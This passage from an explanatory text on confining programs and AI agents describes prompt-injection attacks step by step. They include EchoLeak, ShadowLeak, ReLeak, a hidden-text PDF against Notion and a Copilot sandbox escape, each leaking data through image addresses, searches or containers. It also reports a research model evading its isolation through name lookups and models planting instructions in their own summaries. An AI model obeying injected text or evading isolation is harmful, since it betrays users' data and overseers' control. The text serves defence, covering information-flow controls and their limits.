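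The vendor may own the machine, so Ryoan also has to protect the customer's data from the operating system. Ryoan runs inside an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor encrypts whenever its contents leave the chip. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software that started in the enclave. The customer checks this fingerprint before sending her records, so she knows the vendor's program will run under Ryoan's restrictions.

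Even with the contents encrypted, the vendor could learn something from the size of the answer or from the program's requests to the operating system. Ryoan limits both:

1. The program loads its tax tables and anything else it needs before it receives the customer's records.
2. Once it has the records, it can no longer make system calls. Ryoan provides temporary files in the enclave's memory instead.
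3. Ryoan pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the length of the input, by a rule fixed in advance.
4. After the program has answered, Ryoan erases everything it has learned and resets it for the next request.

The program can still leak data through its running time. Hunt and colleagues proposed making every run take the same time but left this to future work, so their prototype does not close this channel. Allowing only a few possible durations would limit the leak. With eight durations, the program can leak at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request this way.

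Because the program processes each request once and remembers nothing, it can't easily leak the rest of a customer's records later. If she submits the same records again and the program has no source of randomness, it can only send the same three bits. With random numbers, it could pick different bits each time and eventually leak everything in the records if she kept resubmitting them. Ryoan therefore lets the customer decide whether the program may use random numbers.

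Hunt and colleagues compared four applications under Ryoan with the same software on ordinary Linux:

| Application | Extra running time under Ryoan |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 27% |
| Email filtering | 48% |
| Translation | 91% |
| Health analysis | 419% |

The health analysis did worst because each request needed only about a millisecond of work, and Ryoan's overhead exceeded that. These figures are partly estimates because the processors then available lacked some features Ryoan needs, so the researchers simulated the overhead of those features.

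Ryoan saves a copy of the program's memory before the program receives any secrets and restores the changed parts after each request, which takes less than ten milliseconds. Reloading the program each time would have taken much longer. The virus scanner in the email filter took 24 seconds to load its data and about an eighth of a second to check a message.

Ryoan does not close hardware channels. The program can still signal through the processor's cache or through its pattern of memory use, which the operating system can partly observe. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that each weakness compromises Ryoan's goals and would need a separate remedy.

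The vendor also can't receive any output that depends on the customer's records. It can charge a flat fee or one based on the size of her input, but not one that the program calculates from her deductions.

### Which tasks fit a fixed form

Airavat suits computations over large groups, such as totals, averages and some clustering methods. Ryoan suits services that take one request and return one answer to the person who sent it, if the program needs no outside data while it runs. If the answer must be exact and go to someone else, the remaining option is to leave the program as few choices as possible.

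| Output that someone else can read | Acceptable answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible or not eligible | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of sixteen categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| An unchecked amount from 0 to 99,999 dollars | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| A letter with 100 places where either of two wordings would do | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

The letter in this example can carry three taxpayer numbers, and a real letter offers far more choices. The customer cannot calculate N because she cannot list every letter she would accept. She also has no single correct letter to compare it with, and she can read it carefully and find nothing wrong.

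Having a trusted program paraphrase the letter would destroy much of the data that could be hidden in the choice of words. But a faithful paraphrase keeps the content, so the untrusted program could still hide data in its choice of which points to make and which figures to mention. A stricter rewriter could extract a few agreed facts and put them into a standard letter, which would turn free text into a fixed form. The same count applies to an AI agent whose replies must fit a schema, as long as no field accepts free text.

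## How does private data leave an AI model that has tools?

To steal data through an AI agent, an attacker only has to get text to an agent the victim already uses, whereas Lampson's vendor had to get a hostile program onto the customer's machine. If the agent is a mail assistant, anyone who knows the victim's email address can send it text.

### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal websites and chat history. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security built an attack on it, called EchoLeak, that didn't require the victim to open or click anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which works as follows:

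1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like office guidance, but it includes instructions to take the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's message along with her private documents.
3. The model receives the question, the documents and the message as one text. It writes an answer containing an image, and the image's address includes the secret.
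4. Her browser loads the image as soon as the answer appears, which sends the address out.
5. The attacker reads the secret in his server's log.

An attacker can't know what the user will ask, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many topics, such as leave and onboarding new staff. Each section repeated the attacker's instructions, and Copilot retrieved the email for questions on a range of subjects.

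Microsoft had defences at several of these steps. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, but it let the email through because the instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from an allowlist of sites, but one allowed site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through Teams. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email included an instruction not to mention it.

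Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before anyone published it, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, a later attack on the same product, it began with an email and took data from the victim's inbox. The victim had to click a link to send the data out, which EchoLeak did not require. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate how new EchoLeak was when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in real use.

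### No separate place for instructions

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A poorly written website might paste whatever a visitor types as her name into a database command. If she types part of a command instead, she can change what the database does. Programmers prevent this by passing the name separately from the command, so the database never treats it as a command.

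*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, identifies the root cause of prompt injection as the agent keeping all its inputs in a single context. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tool calls deserve different levels of trust, but the model processes them as one sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, which influence the model but don't guarantee that it will treat the parts differently. An attacker's text can imitate a trusted part or draw the model's attention away from one.

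A model that ignored every instruction in its data would be safer but less useful. A user may ask an agent to set up a program by following the steps in a file, or to answer an email differently depending on whether the sender accepts a date. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks, because what the agent should do depends on what it reads. Whether it should follow a particular instruction depends on what the user would have wanted, which may not be clear from the text alone. For example, the EchoLeak email would have been a plausible request if an employee's manager had sent it.

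Ravia compares the attack to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to fetch data for it. Here, Copilot used its access to a company's files to follow instructions in an email from a stranger, who had no right to see those files.

### The trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three properties that together make this theft possible:

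- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate externally.

A mail assistant that can send mail has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An agent that somebody assembles from separately harmless tools may also have all three of these properties. This is Willison's main worry about the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. A vendor can fix its own product but can't control what users connect to it.

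Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email bot. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real mail, which removes B. Or it could send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

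Removing one property stops the theft, but only if it is removed completely. An agent that accepts messages only from trusted senders can still receive untrusted content, because those senders may forward a stranger's message or lose control of their accounts. An agent with no access to the user's files still has the user's prompt, which may be private. Removing external communication means blocking every channel through which data can leave, and the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in a chat window.

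The rule also applies to one session at a time, so memory can undermine it. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday without access to private data and saves a note based on a hostile page. On Tuesday, it reads the note while working on private files with permission to send messages. Together the sessions have all three properties, although neither appears to on its own. The operator can prevent this by treating the note as untrusted, as a system with integrity labels would, or by enforcing Lampson's requirement that a confined program retain nothing.

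Meta allows an agent to change its properties within a session. It can start with web access and then switch permanently to internal systems with communication disabled. This is safe even if the agent has already read a hostile page, provided nothing it later writes can trigger an external request.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to a different part of the rule. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, but he pointed out that this pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that can delete files might do so after reading a hostile web page. Willison's original trifecta is the more precise test when secrecy is the only concern.

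### Leaks without an attacker

Neither framework covers an agent that leaks data by mistake. An agent that reads only trusted mail and can send replies satisfies the Rule of Two, but it may still attach the wrong file or pick the wrong recipient. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that the rule doesn't address.

An agent may also exceed its task while trying to complete it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice-processing agent that finds a subscription it needs is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. Likewise, no hostile text had told the research model to get around its isolation in September 2026, when it sent questions to an outside chatbot through name lookups.

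The untrusted text can come from the model itself, so filtering out strangers' messages does not catch all of it. When a long task fills an agent's context, the system has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Willison, in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, discusses OpenAI's report that some of its models in training put instructions into these summaries that subverted their own later behaviour.

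OpenAI's guide recommends controls that still work when an agent is "mistaken or misaligned". This is close to Lampson's aim of confining an arbitrary program. If the agent has no permission to send a file outside the company, an attempt to send it fails whether an attacker, a misunderstanding or the model's own summary led to it.

### Ways out

Removing external communication is difficult because many features that nobody thinks of as communication can carry data.

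| Exit | What the agent does | How the receiver gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| Image or link preview | Puts the data in an address that software loads automatically | The user's browser or another service requests the address |
| Clickable link | Puts the data in the link's address | The user clicks |
| Search query or page request | Looks up an address or phrase containing the data | The search tool contacts the receiver's server |
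| Message | Sends an email, chat message or invitation | The mail or chat service delivers it |
| Tool argument | Fills in a field when it calls an outside tool | The tool's operator receives the field |
| Shared document | Writes the data into a file or a comment | The receiver opens it |
| Upload to an approved site | Stores a file in the receiver's account there | The receiver logs in |
| Stored memory | Saves the data for a later session | The later session uses another exit |

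Several of these leaks don't require the agent to have its own network connection. The agent writes text, and the request is sent by other software, which the operator may consider part of the display or the filing system. A tool that only reads can also leak data, because the agent chooses what to request.

Who can detect a leak depends partly on where the request carrying the data comes from. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, an email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a company that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might therefore have no record of the leak.

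Some tools provide the whole trifecta by themselves. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read private code, read public comments that anyone can write, and submit changes that other people can see.

### Later attacks on Notion, Copilot and ChatGPT

Notion, a program for notes and company documents, introduced AI agents in September 2025. Schneier's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* describes an attack in which a PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background. The agent was instructed to collect clients' names and revenue from a private file, put them in a web address and pass that address to its search tool. The search sent the data to the attacker's server. Schneier presents this as a demonstration and mentions neither a fix nor any real theft. He thought that nobody yet knew how to defend against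 such attacks.

In 2026, the data-security company Rubrik found a way to take over a Copilot session. The victim uploads an ordinary-looking document containing hidden instructions. These make Copilot run code that escapes from its sandbox and opens a two-way connection to the attacker. The attacker can then ask for documents containing passwords, while the victim sees only a harmless answer about the uploaded document. According to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the sandbox had no internet access, but the machine underneath it did. Rubrik reported the flaw in February, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in April and paid a $48,000 reward. Rubrik presented the attack as research, not as one it had caught criminals using.

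Check Point, which found the name-lookup gap in ChatGPT, also found a way for one customer's data to reach another customer's account. ChatGPT runs code in containers that can't contact each other or the open internet, but they could all reach an internal service for installing software. That service let a container attach notes to its entries, and any other container could read them. The attacker left instructions in these notes, then had to get the victim to use a prompt or shared conversation that told ChatGPT to look for them. In Check Point's test, ChatGPT fetched the victim's Gmail data and left it where the attacker's container could collect it, while answering the victim's question normally. OpenAI has closed this path, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Kemmerer's matrix of shared resources would have exposed the leak if someone had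 included those notes as a resource.

EchoLeak's discoverers, who now work for Cato Networks, returned to Copilot in 2026 and found three more exits. They named the set ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the exits and the dates on which Microsoft closed them:

- Copilot put data in an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched it. Microsoft patched this on 15 November.
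- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's own background software opened the address. The patch came on 11 November.
- Copilot ran code that got around the network restrictions of its sandbox and sent the data directly. Microsoft had patched this on 17 September.

All three attacks began with an email that the victim did not have to open. The first worked like EchoLeak but used Bing instead of Teams, so the 2025 fix had closed one route without removing the general method. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that in the second, the data could leave after the victim had closed the chat. Cato knew of no affected customers.

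Willison found the same pattern in more than a dozen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 onwards. Vendors usually responded quickly by closing the exit, which left the model just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Amazon, for instance, stopped one of its assistants from displaying links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. Closing an exit blocks every injection that relies on it, whatever the injection's wording, but each new feature may add another exit. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another route out of Copilot, which needed one click and could expose login codes as well as mail.

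Researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the accounts reports a theft by criminals. This is only weak reassurance, because thefts could go unnoticed. The EchoLeak email told Copilot to hide the email's involvement, and a company's own records may not show a request that a provider's server made. Microsoft could check its logs only for attacks it already knew about. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools to target agents in this way.

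### Training and detectors

Developers can train a model to keep to the user's task when retrieved text contains other instructions, or to accept instructions only in a certain format. They can also use a detector, often a second, smaller model, to screen text before the agent reads it. Both methods make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out.

Ravia explains that injection detectors are hard to build because injections can appear in any language or tone and on any subject, and because there are few good collections of real ones to train on. ReLeak's emails got past Microsoft's detector 18 months after the company learned how EchoLeak had done so. Copilot refused direct orders in these emails but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

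A detector also has to catch an attack before the agent acts on it. Researchers at Salt Labs sent hidden instructions to Manus, an agent connected to a Gmail account. Manus recognised their first attempts as malicious and stopped. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an obscure notation. Manus decoded and ran it before warning the user, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. The developer has since fixed the flaw.

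How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts to them. A fixed attacker tries a set list of injections written without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

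These figures come from researchers who set out to break each defence, so the figures aren't estimates of how often an ordinary user's agent will fail. They show that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Attacks on products can be just as reliable once someone has found them. ShadowLeak's discoverers reported that it succeeded in every repeated test.

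Evidence from 2026 suggests that this gap remains. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they surveyed used automated search to improve their injections, while developers still evaluated defences mainly against handwritten templates. Cato used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts when it looked for ReLeak. An attacker who does the same needs little skill or patience to adapt to a defence.

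Wang and colleagues also tested eight defences on context-dependent tasks. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Filters that looked only at text needed little computing, but failed against more sophisticated injections. Defences that controlled the agent's actions set firmer limits, but some needed up to three times the computing of an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent couldn't do complex tasks. Several had scored well on older tests largely because they kept the agent from using what it read, which didn't lower their scores on those tests.

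Willison is sceptical of products that advertise a 95% detection rate. If an attacker sends one message to each of a company's 1,000 employees, such a detector lets through about 50. If he sends 20 different messages to one employee and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one will do so about 64% of the time. He may not need to send that many, because he can often buy the same product and test his message on his own account first.

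### Asking the user

When an agent needs all three properties, Meta's rule calls for a person to approve its actions. This can work well for rare and important actions, such as sending a contract, but it works badly when requests are frequent. If an agent requests approval 50 times a day and meets one real attack a year, the user approves about 18,000 harmless requests a year and is likely to stop reading them long before the attack arrives. This is known as approval fatigue. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm a warning, and that approval doesn't suit agents that work in the background.

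A careful user can still approve a leak if she can't see the data being sent. In the Copilot attack of 2024, the link contained stolen data encoded in characters that don't appear on the screen, so a link that looked normal could carry the contents of her inbox. She would also struggle to find data that an agent had encoded in its choice of words.

Private data can leave in many ways that never trigger a request for approval. In EchoLeak, the agent only answered the user's question, and her browser then sent the data out. According to OpenAI's guide, when an agent reads customers' files and drafts replies, requiring approval before it sends a reply does not remove its access to the files or stop a leak by another permitted path.

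An approval step therefore needs to show the user the exact content and destination, and the operator has to block any way of sending data that bypasses it. Software can also make some of these decisions instead of the user. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This prevents the assistant from putting a secret in an address, and nobody has to inspect each one.

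### Several imperfect layers

Vendors recommend combining these defences because no single one is reliable, but each can reduce the number or severity of leaks. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three.

Against an adaptive attacker, however, the layers don't fail independently. The Aim researchers worked through Copilot's defences one at a time and produced a single email that passed all of them. Anyone who had copied that email could have reused it against other companies until Microsoft fixed the vulnerability. The calculation is most accurate for careless attackers and honest mistakes, which are still worth stopping.

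OpenAI argues for layers mainly because they limit what a successful attack can do, and less because their probabilities multiply. In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the code contains text directing the agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions to the agent "a weak defense" here. The stronger layers are rules in other systems that block the software, prevent the agent from merging its own changes and restrict where it can send data. The agent may still propose something harmful, but these rules stop it from taking effect.

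An agent's access to secrets has to be limited before it reads them, because a leak can't be reversed. OpenAI recommends giving an agent credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. The email attack that worked on Copilot may also work on a mail assistant that can open only the conversation it is answering, but the attacker gets only that conversation, not the whole mailbox.

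## Can information-flow control confine an AI agent?

An agent may follow instructions in a stranger's email, and no detector recognises every such email. Information-flow control avoids the need for detection by labelling each text the agent reads with its source and permitted readers. Software outside the model checks these labels before allowing a tool call. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so labels that work well for files and variables soon prevent an agent from doing useful work.

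### One email labels the whole conversation

Suppose the tax customer tells her mail agent to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to her accountant. The emails come from her employer, her bank and a stranger, whose email contains a hidden instruction to send him her last tax return.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an experimental agent from Microsoft that gives every text two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the text, which for an email can be its sender and recipients.

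They first add these labels to a basic agent that reads every result directly. Its context, the whole conversation so far, starts out trusted and readable by anyone because the system labels the user's request that way by default. The three emails are untrusted, and only the customer is allowed to read all three. Once the agent has read them, its context is untrusted and readable only by her.

Everything the model writes from then on gets the same label, even a sentence that has nothing to do with the emails. In an ordinary program, a tracker can determine that `c := a + b` uses only a and b. A model can draw on its whole context for every word, so the tracker has to assume, to be safe, that all of it mattered. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a less strict method, which looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a comparable answer and regenerates the answer from that set alone. The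 answer then needs only the labels of those messages.

Two rules can decide whether a message may leave. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them trusted action and permitted flow:

- **Trusted action.** The agent decided to make the call in a trusted context, and so did whoever or whatever supplied any argument that has to be trusted, such as the recipient's address.
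- **Permitted flow.** Everyone who would receive the data is among its permitted readers.

A message may go out if the user asked for its release or if every recipient is already allowed to read everything in it.

The summary for the accountant fails both, because the agent wrote it in an untrusted context and the accountant isn't a permitted reader of the emails. An attempt to send her tax return to the stranger fails for the same reasons. After a single tool call, the labels have blocked the task as well as the theft, which is an extreme form of label creep.

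### Keeping the planner away from the emails

In 2023 Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern*, which splits the agent in two. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the results in variables, and the planner refers to them by name:

1. `emails = read_emails(3)`
2. `summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these", emails)`
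3. `send(to=accountant, message=summary)`

The stranger can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an empty one. But he can't add a fourth step, because his text never reaches the planner.

The pattern protects the choice of steps, but not the data that goes into them. If the customer asks the agent to send the summary to an address given in one of the emails, the quarantined model has to find that address, and the stranger may supply it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore tracks values as well. Its planning model turns the user's request into a program, which an interpreter runs. Every value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records (Girrens and Wang, 2026, *SPA*). If the policy for `send` requires an address from a trusted source,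 the interpreter blocks the call because this address came from an email.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible. It hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner still sees the trusted parts. The planner can also call `inspect` to read a variable's contents, which changes the label of the planner's context, or `query_llm` to pass the contents to a model without tools and store the answer in a new variable.

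For the customer's request, the labels develop as follows:

| Step | Label of the text or result | Planner's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The customer makes her request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| `read_emails` fetches three emails | Untrusted; customer only; hidden | Trusted; anyone |
| `query_llm` summarises them | Untrusted; customer only; hidden | Trusted; anyone |
| `send` mails the summary to the accountant | The call and the address are trusted | Trusted; anyone |

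The trusted-action rule allows the message to be sent because the customer asked for it and named the accountant, even though the summary is untrusted and he isn't one of its permitted readers. If the planner had first used `inspect` on the emails, its context would have become untrusted and readable only by the customer, and the check would have blocked the message.

Some tasks can't be planned without knowing what the emails contain. For example, the customer might want her accountant to hear about any email that demands a payment. The planner can ask `query_llm` whether there is such an email and restrict the answer to yes or no. The software that generates the answer enforces this restriction. FIDES records the restriction in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. The stranger may still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or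 no can't contain an address or an instruction.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark published in 2024, tests how useful an agent is and how well it resists prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and workplace chat (Slack). Researchers combine these tasks with 36 attacker goals by planting instructions in the data the agent reads. Short programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

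Costa and colleagues tested agents using GPT-4o against an attack whose injected text names the tools the agent should call. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, where the planner could still open a hostile variable and continue. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

That zero partly reflects the researchers' own judgement. AgentDojo's programs counted three successful attacks on FIDES with the checks on, and Costa and colleagues dismissed them after a manual review. The cases they dismissed across all the agents included calls the policy blocked, actions it permitted, and attacks that altered a text without changing what the agent did. They also marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but little evidence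 about whether an operator who didn't know the attacks in advance would choose the right labels.

The checks made both agents much less useful, even without an attack. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o and the unweighted average over the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
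| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent (8 percentage points). With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage was 16%. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context anyway and the model often misused the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

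A better model would not make every task possible. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The checks refuse these tasks by design, because a prompt injection works the same way. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that CaMeL has a similar problem in banking, where turning on its policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes.

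### What an agent can do after a refusal

An agent that stops when a check fails wastes the work it has already done. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that responds to a failed check with a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might have to complete an earlier step, get approval for that one call, or run the data through a trusted tool that removes the secrets.

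It can also start a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation with the same label. The child reads the untrusted page and returns a value in a format the parent set beforehand, such as a ticket number and one of a few severity levels. The system then discards the child's conversation. If the deployment's policy treats values in that format as trusted, the parent's label doesn't change.

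APPA checks both the label the agent already has and the label a call would produce. The second check matters for tools that read and send data in one step. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. If APPA checked only the agent's current label, it would approve the call, because the agent has not read the ledger yet.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks, one built around known threats to agents and the other around longer office tasks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, whereas 30% to 39.5% of attacks on the second benchmark succeeded against unguarded agents. Depending on the model and the prompts, agents using APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks on the first benchmark and 87% to 91% on the second. When the researchers removed the list of remedies, one model's completion rate on the second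 benchmark fell to 35%.

If the 1,320 runs were independent, an attack that worked more than about 0.23% of the time would very probably have succeeded at least once. But they were repeated runs of only 44 task designs. If each design counts as one trial, the same reasoning rules out only success rates above about 6.6%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies the system and designs a new attack, and Kravchenko and colleagues state that observing no successful attacks doesn't prove attacks impossible.

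They did not use AgentDojo, partly because recent models resist its injections without any defence. A defence can't lower an attack success rate that is already zero, so AgentDojo is now more useful for measuring the drawbacks of these defences than the protection they add.

### Agents that remember

Labels also have to persist across sessions. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent reads an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. The next day, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. The agent follows the plan she wants but sends the money to the attacker.

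The SPA system stores each result with its original label. In later sessions, the planner sees only a description of what the result is, not its contents. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker follows the labels through the plan, including both sides of every branch. If a step would use untrusted data where the tool requires trusted data, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner cannot try again, so an attacker can't use rejections to guide it towards a plan that passes.

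With the small model gpt-5.4-nano, none of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. On a version with several requests per task, 0.2% succeeded by AgentDojo's count, which included two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. The label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the longer version.

The checks added little measurable protection in return. Without them, SPA had already reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% on the original benchmark by planning first. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that AgentDojo hardly tests delayed attacks like the one with the invoice. When they let the planner read stored values, which should have made such attacks easier, the success rate on the longer version of the benchmark rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

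### Counting approvals

Comparing agents by how many tasks they complete can understate the benefit of information-flow control. Many real agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, and Kolluri and colleagues point out that label checks can make some of those requests unnecessary. They propose also counting how many approvals an agent needs and how many tasks it completes without any.

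They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. It has to justify opening a variable before it does so, which prevents it from making its context untrusted for no good reason. With the model o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
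| Basic, with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals for the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 37, but Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

Part of the saving comes from asking the user to endorse data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, she can endorse the email once, which marks it as trusted, instead of approving ten actions. But if she misses an instruction hidden in the email, the agent may follow it without asking her again. The experiments assume that a person would stop any action that came from an attack, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a safer approval screen to future work.

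### What explicit secrecy leaves out

The confidentiality property that FIDES enforces is weaker than noninterference. It is called *explicit secrecy*. Let d be all the data that the agent's tools can reach, and let g be the effect on that data of the particular sequence of tool calls the agent made. Write d₁ ~ d₂ when two such states have the same public data. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

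d₁ ~ d₂ implies g(d₁) ~ g(d₂).

The definition requires that the same calls leave the same public traces whatever the secrets are. It does not cover what an observer can learn from which calls the agent made.

Suppose the agent works out whether the customer owes tax, then downloads the payment form from a public website if she does and the refund form if she doesn't. Neither download tool takes an argument, so neither request contains her data, and each request looks the same in the website's log whatever her wages are. Both possible runs therefore satisfy explicit secrecy. But anyone who reads the log learns whether she owes tax, which is one bit. The agent therefore violates noninterference, which compares the two complete runs, because their logs differ.

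An agent can leak information through how many times it repeats a harmless request, or through an error that stops it before the next request. FIDES also does not account for timing or the length of network packets.

Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would, in effect, forbid an agent that has read a secret from making any call that might leave a public trace. Under noninterference, the customer's agent couldn't download either form. Web browsers and other taint-tracking systems accept a similar compromise.

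How serious the gap is depends on who controls the choice. As long as the planner doesn't read the stranger's email, the stranger can't decide which form it downloads, and an honest agent leaks one bit only occasionally. FIDES assumes that the planner is trustworthy. A planner built to leak, like Lampson's confined program, could send a nine-digit taxpayer number through thirty such choices. APPA doesn't rely on the model to obey the policy, but its threat model also excludes covert channels that a malicious model might use.

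### A stronger guarantee

CaMeL tracks some information flows that FIDES ignores. If a program sends an email only when a secret balance is high, CaMeL labels everything inside that branch secret and refuses to send the email. But Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL has the same flaw that Fenton found in the 1970s. It raises a variable's label only in a branch that the program takes, so a program can copy the result of the test into a variable still labelled public, then send the email if that variable is true. The stranger can't simply insert such code, because CaMeL's planner writes the program without reading his email, but a guarantee about every program must also cover programs that contain such code.

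They found a second leak in the software around the interpreter. When a policy stops a program, an ordinary loop that carries no labels can retry it. Whether the policy stops an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, including the conversation with the model. A program can copy the conversation, send the model a prompt and then discard the copy, so programmers can choose to build the dual-model pattern themselves. LLMbda stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

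They proved a form of noninterference for every program in this language, including programs that run code a model has just written, and a computer checked the proof. Because models answer at random, the theorem concerns probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let μ and ν give the probabilities of the results an observer could see. Each may add up to less than 1, because a program may never finish. The theorem guarantees that there is some ω with

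μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r) for every result r, where the values of ω add up to at most 1.

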